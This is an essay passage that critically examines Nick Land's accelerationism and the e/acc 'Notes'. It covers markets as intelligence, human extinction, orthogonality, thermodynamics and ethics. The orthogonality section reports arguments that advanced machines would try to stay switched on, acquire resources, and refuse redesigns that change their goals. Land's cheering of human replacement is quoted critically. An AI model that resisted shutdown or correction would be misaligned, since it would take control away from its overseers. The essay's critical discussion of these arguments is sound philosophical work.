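One of Land's reasons is that markets already do something like thinking. No official knows how much copper the world needs, or which of copper's thousands of uses could manage with aluminium. When copper runs short, its price rises, and millions of people who know nothing about the mines use less of it. In "Machinic Desire" (1993), Land calls markets the "immanent intelligence" of the economy, meaning that the intelligence lies in the system's workings rather than in someone directing it from outside. He concludes that removing markets to free the economy would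 be like removing a person's brain to free him from false beliefs.

The other reason is that human work is a cost to firms, so they will buy machines that do the same work for less. Machines replaced muscle first, then skilled manual work, then some kinds of calculation. The most valuable thing left to replace is intelligence, including the intelligence that designs machines, and once firms can buy that, the loop no longer has to wait for human ideas. Land summarizes this in *Meltdown* when he writes that markets "learn to manufacture intelligence". His forecast from two years earlier has held up much better than his list of dates. He wrote that artificial minds might still need a few decades to surpass biological ones, but that only superstition could make anyone think human rule on Earth had centuries left.

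Land's most notorious sentence describes the history of capitalism as "an invasion from the future" by an artificial intelligence that must build itself out of its enemy's resources. Taken literally, this puts an effect before its cause. In a more sober version, expectations about the future help bring it about. Investors pay for a factory today because of what they expect it to earn in ten years, and Land notes that credit and prices bring the future into present calculations in this way. Likewise, if enough people expect machine intelligence to be enormously profitable, they will pay to build it. This involves only ordinary causes, and the expectation can be wrong, as it is in every investment bubble.

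In "Teleoplexy" (2014) Land restated the theory in a less cyberpunk style. He coined the title word for a purpose that emerges from a process and then feeds back into it. People set up markets and machines as means to their own ends. Competition then selects whatever makes the means more effective, until improving the means is the only thing the whole system reliably does. Land treated the value of capital assets as a rough measure of how far this has gone, and he thought it would rise along with complexity, efficiency, intelligence and the dissipation of free energy. The last of these is close to the physics that e/acc would later put first. *A Marxist heresy?*, a review in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, highlights his hostility in "Teleoplexy" to all "compensatory action", above all by the state, which he saw as holding the process back.

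Whether any of this amounts to an intelligence depends on how much the word implies. In a weak sense, a process is intelligent if it solves problems, even with no understanding of them. Evolution produced the eye without understanding optics, and markets solve problems that no participant understands. In a stronger sense, an intelligent being has aims, foresees obstacles and acts to avoid them, and the evidence that capital does this is poor. Markets crash even when many participants saw the crash coming. A feedback loop can also grow without aiming to, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the noise gets louder. Land would deny that growing and aiming to grow are different. Following Deleuze and Guattari, he uses "desire" for the way a machine operates, with no inner wish behind it, so for him a process that reliably expands already desires expansion. But if he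 uses the word that way, he can't also rely on its ordinary meaning to suggest that capital will outwit people who try to stop it.

### What becomes of people

Land's view of the human future rests on a theory about the origin of life. The Scottish chemist Graham Cairns-Smith proposed that the first things on Earth to copy themselves were crystals in clay, and that the ancestors of DNA began as parts of those crystals. The roboticist Hans Moravec added that the new molecules took over more and more of the copying until they could do without the crystals, and he thought machines were beginning to take over from DNA in much the same way. Land quotes him at length in "Machinic Desire". Land, who wrote of capital in 2017 that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," sees human beings as supporting capital in the way the clay supported the ancestors of DNA.

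The comparison leaves open what happens to the host. Clay still existed after life stopped needing it, but it no longer mattered to what came next. Land's best-known line, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", comes from "Meltdown". That could also mean that people die, or that they change until the word "human" no longer fits them. In the same talk, Land imagines workers merging with their machines. Most of his readers think the line means that people die. The media theorist McKenzie Wark (2017), in *On Nick Land*, concludes that in these texts capital is the only agent and "what it accelerates is extinction". Vincent Le calls the whole philosophy ecstatic about human extinction.

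Land predicts human extinction, welcomes it, and holds that nobody has a choice in the matter. These are three separate positions, though he sometimes takes all of them on the same page.

Land's prediction needs more support than he gives it. Capital depends on people as workers, customers and owners, so it has no obvious way to get rid of them, and it would destroy itself if it did so too soon. Land answers that this dependence is shrinking, a claim about technology that evidence could confirm or refute. Compact's *The Dialectic of Dark Enlightenment* objects that the prophecy gives history a fixed goal, and finds it "far too optimistic" for that reason, since even a horrifying ending would give history a point. Land explicitly rejected the idea of a goal set in advance, but he needed something very like one to be confident that the feedback loop would run to the end and not stall, as many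 loops do.

Land welcomes the outcome, which is clear mainly from his tone. "Humanity recedes like a loathsome dream", he wrote in "Circuitries", with no sign of regret. Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) observes that Land "does not avoid the question of human extinction. He embraces it." In "Machinic Desire" he also recommends pressing for ever less restricted markets because they tear down the existing social order. In these passages he holds something close to the priority claim, because he clearly sees that the growth of machine intelligence conflicts with human survival and sides with the machines.

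But he also denies that anyone is in a position to take sides. He wrote in 1992 that we are already taking part in the process "regardless of what we think", and that it is stupid to believe it can be stopped. By 2017 he was arguing that deliberation takes time, and that people assume they will always have about as much of it as before. If events keep speeding up while parliaments and courts do not, the time available for each decision shrinks until there is too little to decide anything. A public debate about whether to accelerate would then begin only when it was too late to slow down.

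It is a serious worry about institutions, and people who want to slow AI down often share it, but it doesn't show that control is impossible. Governments took more than a decade to respond to the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons, a profitable family of industrial chemicals, were destroying the ozone layer, but in 1987 they agreed to phase the chemicals out, and they largely did. AI may develop too fast for a similar response, though that depends partly on what people decide in the meantime.

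Land's denial of choice also fits badly with his recommendation to free the markets, since there is no point in urging people to act if nothing they do makes a difference. He could say that the process produces his urging too. That would be consistent, but it would give readers no reason to agree with him. It would also take him out of the argument about priorities, because ranking growth above survival means saying what people should choose, and on this view they have no choice.

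### The dispute over orthogonality

Land had described machines that outgrow human purposes without explaining what purposes they would have instead. He took up that question on his blog, where he attacked the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the thesis in 2012. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In the standard example, a machine far more intelligent than any human has the single final goal of making paper clips, and it turns the Earth into paper clips.

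In "Against Orthogonality" (2013), Land begins with a point that his opponents accept. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that nearly all machines, even those with very different final goals, would try to stay switched on, acquire resources and make themselves more capable, because those things help with almost any task. Land argues that these shared instrumental drives are the only real purposes there are, since nature has only ever produced final goals by letting some means grow out of all proportion. He also argues that an intelligence which uses itself to improve itself will beat any rival that spends effort on other things. He concludes that self-improvement is the only goal that lasts in a competitive world, and that a machine able to redesign itself without limit would be an idiot if it still cared about paper clips.

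The standard reply is that something useful for every goal need not become the final goal. Nearly everyone needs money, whether to raise children or to climb mountains, but most people don't end up wanting it for its own sake. The paper-clip machine has a good reason to become more intelligent, because it will then make more paper clips. It also has a good reason to refuse any redesign that would make it brilliant but indifferent to paper clips, because it would then make very few.

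Competition supports the argument less than Land supposes. While it has rivals, the paper-clip machine can put all its resources into improving itself and build its factories later. It then behaves just like a machine that values intelligence for its own sake, so competition cannot favour one over the other. They start to behave differently only when one is far enough ahead to put resources into something else, and by then no rival is left that could overtake it while it makes paper clips.

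Land has a better defence, which is that preserving a goal makes self-improvement harder. A machine trying to keep its successors making paper clips must check every redesign for side effects on that goal and reject any it can't be sure about. A rival that doesn't try to preserve its goal can skip the checks. If checking is hard and the competition never ends, the rival's successors might win, and their goals would drift towards whatever helps a mind compete. Nobody knows how much harder preserving a goal would make self-improvement for a very capable machine. Even a large effect would show only which goals tend to survive, while the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goals and intelligence are possible, so the two claims could both be true.

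The evidence from nature is mixed too. Animals seek food and sex for their own sake, though both began as means to leaving offspring, and people who use contraception seek sex while avoiding reproduction. So Land is right that means can turn into ends. But evolution turned many means into ends, including warmth, play and the company of friends, and intelligence has not emerged as the one that outlasts the rest, while bacteria have thrived for over three billion years without it.

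In a later post, "Will-to-Think", Land made a more direct appeal by changing a thought experiment that defenders of orthogonality often use. In their version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't now want people to die. Land's pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, at the risk that he might then revise his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that refusing it means trusting something other than intelligence to tell you what is right. He thinks this is self-contradictory, because a better mind would handle any problem we have better.

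This argument has some force. Most people hope that understanding more would make them wiser, and someone who refuses ever to risk a change of mind is not thinking well. But Gandhi can still decline the pill without contradicting himself. He may trust intelligence to discover facts and choose effective methods, yet doubt that a much cleverer being would care about the same people he does. More thinking would lead him to better values only if such values exist to be discovered and discovering them would motivate him. Defenders of orthogonality deny this, so Land's example of the pill only restates the disagreement.

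### Critics on the left

The British critic Benjamin Noys coined the name accelerationism in 2010 as a criticism of a strand of French theory whose followers wanted to make capitalism more extreme in the hope of getting beyond it, on the principle that worse is better. He later called Land's version "Deleuzian Thatcherism". In the 1990s Land promised that market forces would break free even of capitalism's control, but in practice he asked for much the same things as Thatcher's government had in the 1980s, fewer rules and a smaller state. According to *A Marxist heresy?*, Land had dropped the idea of a future beyond capitalism altogether by the time of "Teleoplexy". The review adds that a theory which values newness for its own sake ends up imitating a shop window, where the latest product always replaces the last and nothing changes.

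Land had prepared an answer long before. He wrote in 1993 that critics had only ever attacked an early form of capitalism, which capital was about to scrap. In 2017 he went further: "The process is not to be critiqued. The process is the critique." He means that capital destroys its own arrangements more thoroughly than any revolutionary could. This has sometimes been true, but the same reply would work equally well against any objection, which is a bad sign. The philosopher Reza Negarestani, in Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), complains of a position that "immunizes itself against reasons".

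Ray Brassier, a philosopher who had known Land at Warwick and later co-edited *Fanged Noumena*, made a deeper criticism in a talk in London in 2010. Land wanted to intensify the process until it dissolved the human subject. Brassier argued that someone has to do the intensifying, and that the closer the project comes to success, the less remains of anyone who could want it, carry it on or notice that it had worked. He also objected to what Land had praised in "Meltdown" as "a tactics without a strategy", a kind of sabotage with no plan behind it. Brassier warned that in practice, people who have tactics but no strategy end up serving someone who has one, probably an ordinary free-market capitalist rather than an alien intelligence.

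Land can answer the first half of this by saying that the process never needed anyone to want it, just as the mill owners produced modernity without wanting it. That is a fair answer if he is only predicting, but not if he is recommending, because a recommendation needs someone to act on it and a reason for them to care. The second half has held up well. From 2012 Land became a leading writer of "neoreaction", an online movement against democracy, and gave it its other name, the Dark Enlightenment. *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* says he treats modern politics as constantly transferring resources from productive people to unproductive ones. In 2017 Brassier remarked that Land had gone from announcing the death of politics to holding perfectly standard reactionary opinions.

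In *#Accelerate Manifesto for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Alex Williams and Nick Srnicek, who also wanted acceleration, accuse Land of confusing it with speed. They say capitalism moves fast but always within the same narrow limits, whereas real acceleration would include the ability to steer. They also restore the half of Deleuze and Guattari that Land had played down, and point out that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan combined deregulation with Victorian family values. They argue that capitalism now holds technology back through patent wars and a constant supply of slightly better gadgets. They propose a planned economy with shorter working hours instead.

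Land replied that left-wing accelerationists were drawing an artificial distinction between capitalism and technological progress. He wrote that whatever keeps society accelerating will necessarily be capital, so left-wing accelerationism could never gain momentum. He noted with some satisfaction that by 2017 it seemed to have turned back into ordinary socialism.

Land was right about what became of the movement, and the complaint about gadgets now looks weak. *The no-human future* describes a single project, Stargate, in which OpenAI, SoftBank and others aim to invest up to $500 billion in AI by 2029. But Land's main argument, that nothing except capital accelerates, is true only because of how he defines capital. The American government ran the project that built the atomic bomb, and it paid for the research network that grew into the internet. If those don't count as capital, the argument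 is false. If they count because they sped things up, then "capital" no longer means private firms competing in free markets, and Land loses his reason for thinking that the state can only get in the way.

Williams and Srnicek's argument also has a gap. They call for steering technology, but *A Marxist heresy?* points out that steering is not a kind of speed, so they are really asking who should control technology, which is an older socialist question. Wark thinks Land should have asked it too. In "Meltdown", Land imagines artificial intelligence emerging as a slave, as somebody's property, but never asks who owns it.

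### How people read Land now

After years as a cult author, Land has found a much larger audience. In *Nick Land the dark magus of AI*, d'Ancona treats him as a thinker whom it is dangerous to ignore. Le returns to Land's early work and finds one motive behind all his political changes, a wish to attack human narcissism. On Le's reading, Land wanted to force people to see that they will die, that nothing they value will survive, and that reality does not revolve around them. In the late 1980s Land thought a revolution could do this. Around 1993 he decided that capitalism would do it better, because it was on course to produce minds that would make our own look small and accidental.

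This reading explains well how a critic of apartheid became a champion of the market. It fits less well with the posts on orthogonality, in which Land seems to care about intelligence itself and to treat human pride mostly as a target. But it does show how far he is from the technology investors who now quote him. Le contrasts him with those who say that the machines work for us, since Land's whole purpose was to deny that claim.

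Noys (2025), in *The Corpse of Accelerationism*, is less inclined to separate Land from his heirs. He sees e/acc as a corporate revival of right-wing accelerationism that presents the dystopia as a promise. He traces the problem to the way Land, like the Italian Futurists who worshipped speed and machines before the First World War, made technology into a myth. A power station, for example, has owners, engineers and customers, and people can argue about who should run it and for whose benefit. Noys thinks these are the questions that matter, but they start to look petty when a writer describes the power station as a limb of a vast being arriving from the future.

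## The founding texts of 2022: from physics to markets to machine minds

Four pseudonymous Twitter users launched effective accelerationism at the end of May 2022. One of them, @creatine_cycle, tweeted "Just invented a new philosophy with the boys" and tagged the other three: Beff Jezos, bayeslord, and an account that went by both swarthy and zestular. According to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*, swarthy published on 31 May a newsletter defining the philosophy.

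In the March 2023 conversation that diyhpl.us transcribed, Jezos recalled that the group had bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers, and had chosen its name partly to troll them. He also said that talented friends had read so many predictions of doom that they despaired of the future, and that he had heard some had killed themselves. In response, he wanted to design a culture that would spread optimism and encourage people to build things.

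Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, quotes a manifesto that is almost certainly swarthy's essay. The manifesto describes the universe as "an optimization process creating life which constantly expands" and the engine of technology and markets as something that "cannot be stopped". Its stated aim is to make a "technocapital singularity" as probable as possible so that new forms of consciousness can flourish. This singularity is a point beyond which technology and markets develop too fast for anyone to foresee the results. Santiago Cortés reads the manifesto as a call to build systems that protect human consciousness and any new kinds that emerge. If nothing can stop the process, it is odd to ask people to make its outcome more probable, a difficulty Land also faced. Swarthy could reply that a civilization might still collapse before reaching the singularity.

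### The argument of the *Notes*

Jezos and bayeslord published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* on 10 July 2022. They described it as a quickly assembled list of points, and a reader has to supply some of the connections. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Matter that receives energy from outside rearranges itself to extract more of it, and life began in this way. Futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy are exponentially more probable than others.
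2. Evolution is a special case. Things that copy themselves use up free energy faster as they multiply, so physics favours them.
3. Intelligence is the same kind of adaptation on a shorter timescale, because it lets a living thing spot patterns that lead to resources. Consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough.
4. Companies, states and other groups are organisms made of many people. Under capitalism they compete, and resources go to those that are useful to civilization, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
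5. Competition among many different approaches finds resources better than central control does. Planners can't predict such a complicated system, and they suppress the variety it needs to adapt.
6. People should therefore help the process to accelerate, and let markets discover what new technologies are good for.
7. Most free energy lies far from Earth. Intelligence will have to move into non-biological materials to reach it, and e/acc has no special loyalty to biology.

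The claims up to the failure of central control are factual, so evidence can support or undermine them whether or not they justify a recommendation.

In the 2023 conversation, bayeslord said the founders were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals, so they just published the principles. He thought this brevity had helped the movement spread, because it gave critics less to attack. It also let critics and supporters fill the gaps as they liked.

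### Three theorems under one name

Jezos and bayeslord derive their physics from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem". No such theorem exists; the name combines three results, including Crooks's relation between a process and its reverse.

The American physicist Christopher Jarzynski published another of them in 1997:

⟨e^(−W/kT)⟩ = e^(−ΔF/kT)

W is the work an experimenter does in one run of a process, ΔF is the change in free energy, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. The angle brackets mean an average over many runs. Someone who stretches a molecule quickly and wastefully, hundreds of times, can use this equation to calculate how little work an infinitely slow stretch would have taken.

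The fluctuation-dissipation theorem, which is decades older, relates how a system jiggles when left alone to the friction it meets when pushed slightly. A pollen grain in water jiggles because water molecules strike it from all sides, and the same molecules slow it down when it moves. Physicists can therefore calculate the drag by measuring the jiggling.

The three results are closely related. Adding up Crooks's relation over all possible amounts of work gives Jarzynski's equation, and for small disturbances both lead to the older theorem. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats the phrase as name-dropping and describes the whole philosophy as a "thin philosophical veneer" on the industry's old impulses. The wrong name would matter little if the conclusion followed from any of the three results, but none of them ranks possible futures by how much energy they use. England's formula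 compares futures, but dissipation is only one of its four terms.

### Where the Earth's energy goes

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates almost exactly as much into space as heat. Humans use about 2 × 10¹³ watts, one six-thousandth of that. Plants and algae store roughly a thousandth of the sunlight in their tissues, and they and the creatures that feed on them soon turn most of it into heat. The rest warms land, sea and air, or drives winds and rain, whose energy also ends up as heat. Nearly all this dissipation would continue on a lifeless Earth.

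The colour of the ground can affect how much heat the Earth gives off more than all human energy use does. The Sahara reflects about a third of the sunlight that reaches it. Painting all nine million square kilometres black would add about 7 × 10¹⁴ watts to the Earth's heat output, over thirty times what humanity adds. Mercury is smaller than the Earth but so much closer to the sun that it receives about the same amount of sunlight, yet, as *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out, it has no life.

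Fossil fuels change the comparison less than one might expect, because burning them releases energy that plants stored from sunlight millions of years ago. Nuclear reactors release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, but nobody built one until the 1940s, so they can't help explain why complex life arose. A civilization that ran entirely on solar panels would mostly dissipate sunlight that bare ground would have dissipated anyway.

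Jezos and bayeslord could answer that they care about what happens to energy on its way to becoming heat. Their wording shifts from converting free energy "to more entropy" early in the *Notes* to converting it "to utility" later. A desert produces entropy as well as a city does, but it is useless for producing utility. If utility means useful work, they are right that a growing civilization gets more of it from the same sunlight. But the formula they rely on counts the energy that matter absorbs and dissipates, whether or not anyone benefits, so it doesn't support the idea that nature tends towards utility. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* suggests that a "thermodynamic GDP", which would count the useful work extracted along the way, might describe life better than dissipation does. Its author doesn't expect simple laws to govern that quantity either.

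### The universe as a whole

England's formula requires a heat bath and an outside force that does work. The Earth has both, with the sun as the source of work and cold space as the bath. The formula doesn't fit the universe as a whole, because nothing known outside it supplies free energy. The universe is using up the free energy it began with, and ordinary thermodynamics predicts that it will end close to equilibrium, with almost no energy left that can do work.

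*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* allows that the universe might have a kind of heat bath in the extremely faint radiation from the cosmic event horizon. Galaxies beyond this horizon recede too fast for the light they emit now ever to reach us. But without a driving force, the formula still doesn't apply. An accelerationist could apply the formula only to the many parts of the universe that do qualify, such as planets near stars. That would replace a "will of the universe" with many local possibilities, each depending on chemistry that the formula can't supply. The formula also gives the odds only for a chosen period, and a planet can get stuck in a lifeless state for far longer than stars last.

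Accelerationists do have a good point that, in the long run, an advanced civilization could dissipate a large amount of energy. Only about one part in two billion of the sun's light strikes the Earth, and most of the rest will travel through empty space for billions of years. If a civilization surrounded the sun with solar collectors and gave off the waste heat at room temperature, that heat would carry nearly twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight.

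But a thick cloud of dust around a star has a similar effect, and black holes far outdo both. The astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver estimate that black holes contain more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy as all the stars in the observable universe. Burning a kilogram of sugar at room temperature produces about 4 × 10²⁷ units of entropy, while dropping it into a black hole ten times as heavy as the sun produces about 10⁴⁸. If the universe did favour whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour matter falling into black holes over the building of civilizations.

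Since physics doesn't single out intelligence, the claim that nature favours it has to rest on biology and economics. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so it has to be useful enough to justify that energy. After the sighted ancestors of Mexican cavefish moved into dark caves, their descendants lost their eyes and much of the brain tissue used for sight. Jezos and bayeslord write that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored" because they help organizations adapt and find resources. This is plausible in a modern economy, where a new idea can be worth billions, but it depends on the setting.

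### Fisher's theorem and what it leaves out

Jezos and bayeslord add to Land's idea of capitalism as an intelligence the claim that competition typically sends resources to organizations that are useful to civilization as a whole. A firm prospers when customers pay more than its costs, which is often a sign that it is useful. But a firm can also harm people who have no dealings with it. In the 1920s American companies began adding lead to petrol, a cheap way to make engines run smoothly. Leaded petrol was profitable for decades while it damaged children's brains, and competition gave no company a reason to stop. Governments began forcing the lead out in the 1970s, and in 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

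To show that variety beats control, the *Notes* cite a theorem that the British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Roughly, natural selection raises the average fitness of a population faster when its members' inherited fitness varies more. Fitness here means the number of offspring an individual leaves. If each generation replaces the last and offspring are exactly as fit as their parents, the rule is:

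Δw̄ = Var(w) / w̄

Here w̄ is the average fitness and Δw̄ is its rise in one generation. Var(w) is the variance of fitness, the average squared distance from the mean.

Suppose half of a population leave 1.0 offspring each and the other half leave 1.2. The average is 1.1, and everyone is 0.1 away from it, so the variance is 0.01. The average should rise by 0.01 / 1.1, or about 0.009. Counting the offspring gives the same answer. If there are 100 parents, the two halves leave 50 and 60 offspring. The fitter type now makes up 60 out of 110, and the new average is about 1.109. If everyone had started with the same fitness, selection would not have changed the average.

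So Jezos and bayeslord are right that a population without variety can't improve by selection. But selection also uses up variety. After 20 generations, the fitter type makes up 97% of the population and the average fitness is 1.195. The average can't pass 1.2 unless new types appear, and the theorem doesn't explain where those come from. In nature, most mutations that affect fitness are harmful.

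Average fitness can also rise faster in a population that ends up smaller. Suppose the weaker half leave only 0.6 offspring each instead of 1.0. The variance in fitness is then nine times as large, and after three generations average fitness has climbed to 1.133, compared with 1.127 in the original population. But 100 founders of the original population have 136 descendants at that point, while 100 founders of the more varied one have 97. The average rose faster because the weaker type left so few descendants. That may be acceptable for companies, whose staff can find other jobs when they fail, but it is a poor model for policy towards people.

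Fisher's result covers only the change that selection causes while everything else stays the same, as the American theorist George Price made clear in 1972. But competition often changes those other conditions. Lotka's tall plant gains by shading its neighbours, but once selection has made them all tall, none gets more light than before. Companies that keep raising their advertising budgets to match one another can end up in the same position.

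### The case against central control

The best argument for decentralized trial and error is that often nobody knows in advance which approach will work. This argument doesn't depend on Fisher or thermodynamics. If many people can try their own ideas at their own expense, most failures will be small and others can copy the successes. In 1903 the American government was relying on Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, to build a flying machine, and the War Department had given him $50,000. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River on 8 December. Nine days later the Wright brothers, two bicycle makers from Ohio, flew a machine that had cost them about $1,000.

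Jezos and bayeslord also rightly note that information gets worse as it travels up a hierarchy and that corruption at the top damages everything below. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people starved.

Jezos and bayeslord also argue that society is too chaotic for any planner to control, especially one who relies on models simple enough for humans to understand. This argument is weaker, because control doesn't always require prediction. Nobody can forecast a particular storm a year ahead, but engineers can still build flood defences, and a government can require crash tests without knowing what cars will look like in 2050. The argument also undermines the movement's own optimism, because if society is too complicated to predict, nobody can be confident that speeding it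 up will lead to "greater and smarter civilizations". The two writers describe their own attitude to the process as "having faith".

In the conversation transcribed by diyhpl.us, Jezos used the pandemic as his example. China chose one policy for the whole country, while American states tried different policies and, he argued, found the best balance between caution and growth much sooner. States did learn from one another, and China kept its lockdowns long after most countries had abandoned theirs. But infected people cross state lines, so one state's policy could cause outbreaks in its neighbours, and more than a million Americans died. America's greatest success against the virus combined central funding with variety. The federal government backed several vaccines, based on three different technologies, before anyone knew which would work.

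Governments can therefore create variety as well as suppress it, and markets can suppress it too, as when a dominant firm buys up its rivals. The *Notes* partly allow for this. Jezos and bayeslord accept hierarchies as part of civilization's intelligence, provided the hierarchies keep adapting, and they object to "over-regulating" rather than to all rules. In a footnote they welcome the idea of "network states", communities that organize online and govern themselves. Many such states, each with its own rules, would compete for members and money, and several good models of government would emerge.

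Trial and error works only if someone survives the errors. Jezos conceded in 2023 that more variance brings "more potential for downside", but he thought the larger upside made up for it. That reasoning suits Langley's aircraft, which at worst could have killed its pilot. But if each of 100 trials has a 1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving them all is 37%, however valuable the successes. People who fear advanced AI think some of the trials carry this kind of risk.

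His co-author, Bayeslord, feared an irreversible mistake in the other direction. He said he was unsettled by Nick Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Bostrom considered that a future invention might make it easy for a few people to destroy civilization, and argued that preventing this might take intensive surveillance and much stronger global government. Bayeslord took this as a recommendation and worried that powerful people would follow it. His fear deserves the same weight as the fear of AI, because if a world government went wrong, no one outside it could try something else. A serious case for or against regulating AI has to include a comparison of the two dangers, and a general preference for variety is no substitute for that comparison.

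### Would unconscious machines lose?

Machines might spread through space, capture enormous amounts of energy and feel nothing. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes Bostrom as calling this a form of existential catastrophe. Torres explains that on this view a being without consciousness matters no more morally than a rock. Jezos and bayeslord dismiss the danger in a single sentence, writing that "zombie" forms of higher intelligence will be at a "thermodynamic/evolutionary disadvantage" compared with conscious ones.

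Philosophers usually use "zombie" to mean an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Such a zombie couldn't be at a disadvantage, because it would succeed just as often as its conscious twin. Jezos and bayeslord must mean a highly capable machine that works differently from a conscious mind, and less well.

Some evidence supports their view. Some people with damage to the visual parts of the brain can point to an object they insist they can't see, but only when asked to guess. They wouldn't reach for a glass of water there on their own. This suggests that conscious experience goes with making information available to the whole mind, for planning, memory and speech. A machine that plans well might need a similar arrangement, and so might be conscious. Consciousness also seems to depend on brain tissue that uses a lot of energy, and evolution would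 be unlikely to preserve that tissue if it did nothing useful.

But sharing information might be the useful part, and experience might only accompany it in brains, as the sound of a heartbeat accompanies the pumping of blood. An artificial heart can pump without the beat. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for about two decades, and few people think they feel anything. Competition selects machines for what they do, so if experience uses energy and adds no ability, unconscious machines will have the advantage.

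The *Notes* also suggest a different answer, that consciousness appears by itself once intelligence passes some threshold, much as water freezes below a certain temperature. If so, highly intelligent zombies could not exist, and conscious machines would not have to outcompete them. But Jezos and bayeslord only "posit" the threshold, and there is no agreed test for whether a machine has crossed it. Even if conscious machines would win a long contest, an unconscious system that got far enough ahead might prevent the contest from ever starting.

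Still, the attempt to reassure readers is good evidence that the two men care about more than energy use. Otherwise, it wouldn't matter to them whether the machines were conscious.

### What the *Notes* say about human extinction

Jezos and bayeslord never write that human beings will or should die out. Palladium nevertheless concluded in 2023 that the movement's aim is "to accelerate the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". Its argument adds the premise that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do whatever human minds can) would replace us. Anyone who accepts that premise and still wants the technology as soon as possible seems to be choosing extinction, but someone who expects machines to serve people or live alongside them can want it just as soon without wanting anyone to die.

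Some passages do make Palladium's reading plausible. Jezos and bayeslord write that human intelligence would never have emerged if every species among our ancestors had been scared of "evolutionary forks from itself". A fork is a point where one lineage splits into two. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated millions of years ago, and both lineages are still here. Neanderthals and modern humans also came from a common ancestor, but the Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. The comparison with evolution is therefore compatible with both coexistence and extinction, and a species can have good reason to fear a fork.

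The two men do care about some kind of survival. They want intelligence to become independent of any one material and to find energy beyond the solar system, "to maintain the very special state of matter that is life and intelligence". A future with intelligent machines would meet that goal whether or not it included people. Their word for moving consciousness into other materials, "transduced", suggests that something of the original survives, as a tune does when a microphone turns sound into an electrical signal, but what survives need not be any particular person's mind.

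Someone can be open to non-biological successors and still care about human deaths. Truthdig points out that many of e/acc's opponents are open to them too. It quotes Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on preventing human extinction, as warning that preserving humanity forever as it is now "may also squander our legacy". Ord wants people to get through the present dangers and then decide carefully what to become.

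Jezos and bayeslord also call keeping humanity and civilization "in a static equilibrium" a recipe for catastrophic failure. Few people who worry about AI want such an equilibrium. Most of them fear a civilization that keeps growing without any people in it, and the *Notes* offer no reassurance about that.

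## Whether the direction of nature can tell people what to value

Even if Jezos and bayeslord were right that nature tends towards civilizations that capture more energy and contain more intelligence, people would still have to decide whether that is good, and whether it is good enough to put ahead of their own survival. Victorian writers argued over almost the same question, but about evolution rather than thermodynamics.

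### Spencer, Huxley and the ethics of evolution

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought that evolution led toward morality. In *The Evolution of Conduct* (1879), he wrote that population growth forces the highest type of creature to live ever closer to others of its kind. He concluded that conduct "gains ethical sanction" as it becomes less warlike and more industrial, and as people help one another instead of hindering one another.

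Nick Land finds nearly the opposite in the same natural history. As Wolf Tivy summarizes him in Palladium, Land holds that intelligence grows out of struggle, in wars, markets and arms races, and decays whenever life is peaceful. Jezos and bayeslord find rising energy use there. The history of life contains plenty of each, so each writer needs another reason to admire the part he picked.

The biologist T. H. Huxley disagreed with Spencer. In *Evolution and Ethics*, a lecture he gave at Oxford in May 1893, he argued that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist", because evolution produced our cruel impulses as well as our kind ones. He also thought the phrase "survival of the fittest" misled people, since "fittest" sounds like "best". He pointed out that if the climate cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that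 turn snow red. Huxley had defended Darwin for over thirty years, and Andrew Seth remarked in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893) that the lecture had the air of a retraction, coming from a prophet of evolution.

Huxley then said that society makes moral progress by combating the "cosmic process", his name for the struggle for existence. But if nature's direction is no guide to what is good, neither is the opposite direction. Parents' love for their children helped our ancestors leave descendants, but that is no reason to fight it. Huxley needed only the weaker claim that people may judge each natural tendency on its merits and resist the bad ones where they can.

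### Moore's objection

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore made the logical point more precisely. In "Naturalistic Ethics", a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he complained that Spencer argued at length that some conduct is more evolved and then claimed to have proved it better, "without any warning that he has omitted the most essential step". Moore thought the French philosopher Jean-Marie Guyau was an even clearer case. Guyau's ideal was the "expansion and intensity of life", a phrase that would fit in an e/acc manifesto.

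Moore called the underlying mistake the naturalistic fallacy. He believed goodness is a simple property, which nobody can define in terms of anything the sciences study. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* notes, he accused hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham of the fallacy too. His best-known test of a definition is whether it leaves a question open. Someone who understands the words can't wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried, but can know that a change will raise energy use and still wonder whether it is good. So "good" doesn't mean "tending to raise energy use".

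Moore's test settles less than he hoped, because people could once wonder whether water was H₂O, and it is. An accelerationist might claim that goodness will likewise turn out to be growth. But chemists could show that H₂O explains how water boils, freezes and dissolves salt. Growth would similarly have to explain why honesty is good and cruelty is bad, and it is hard to see how it could.

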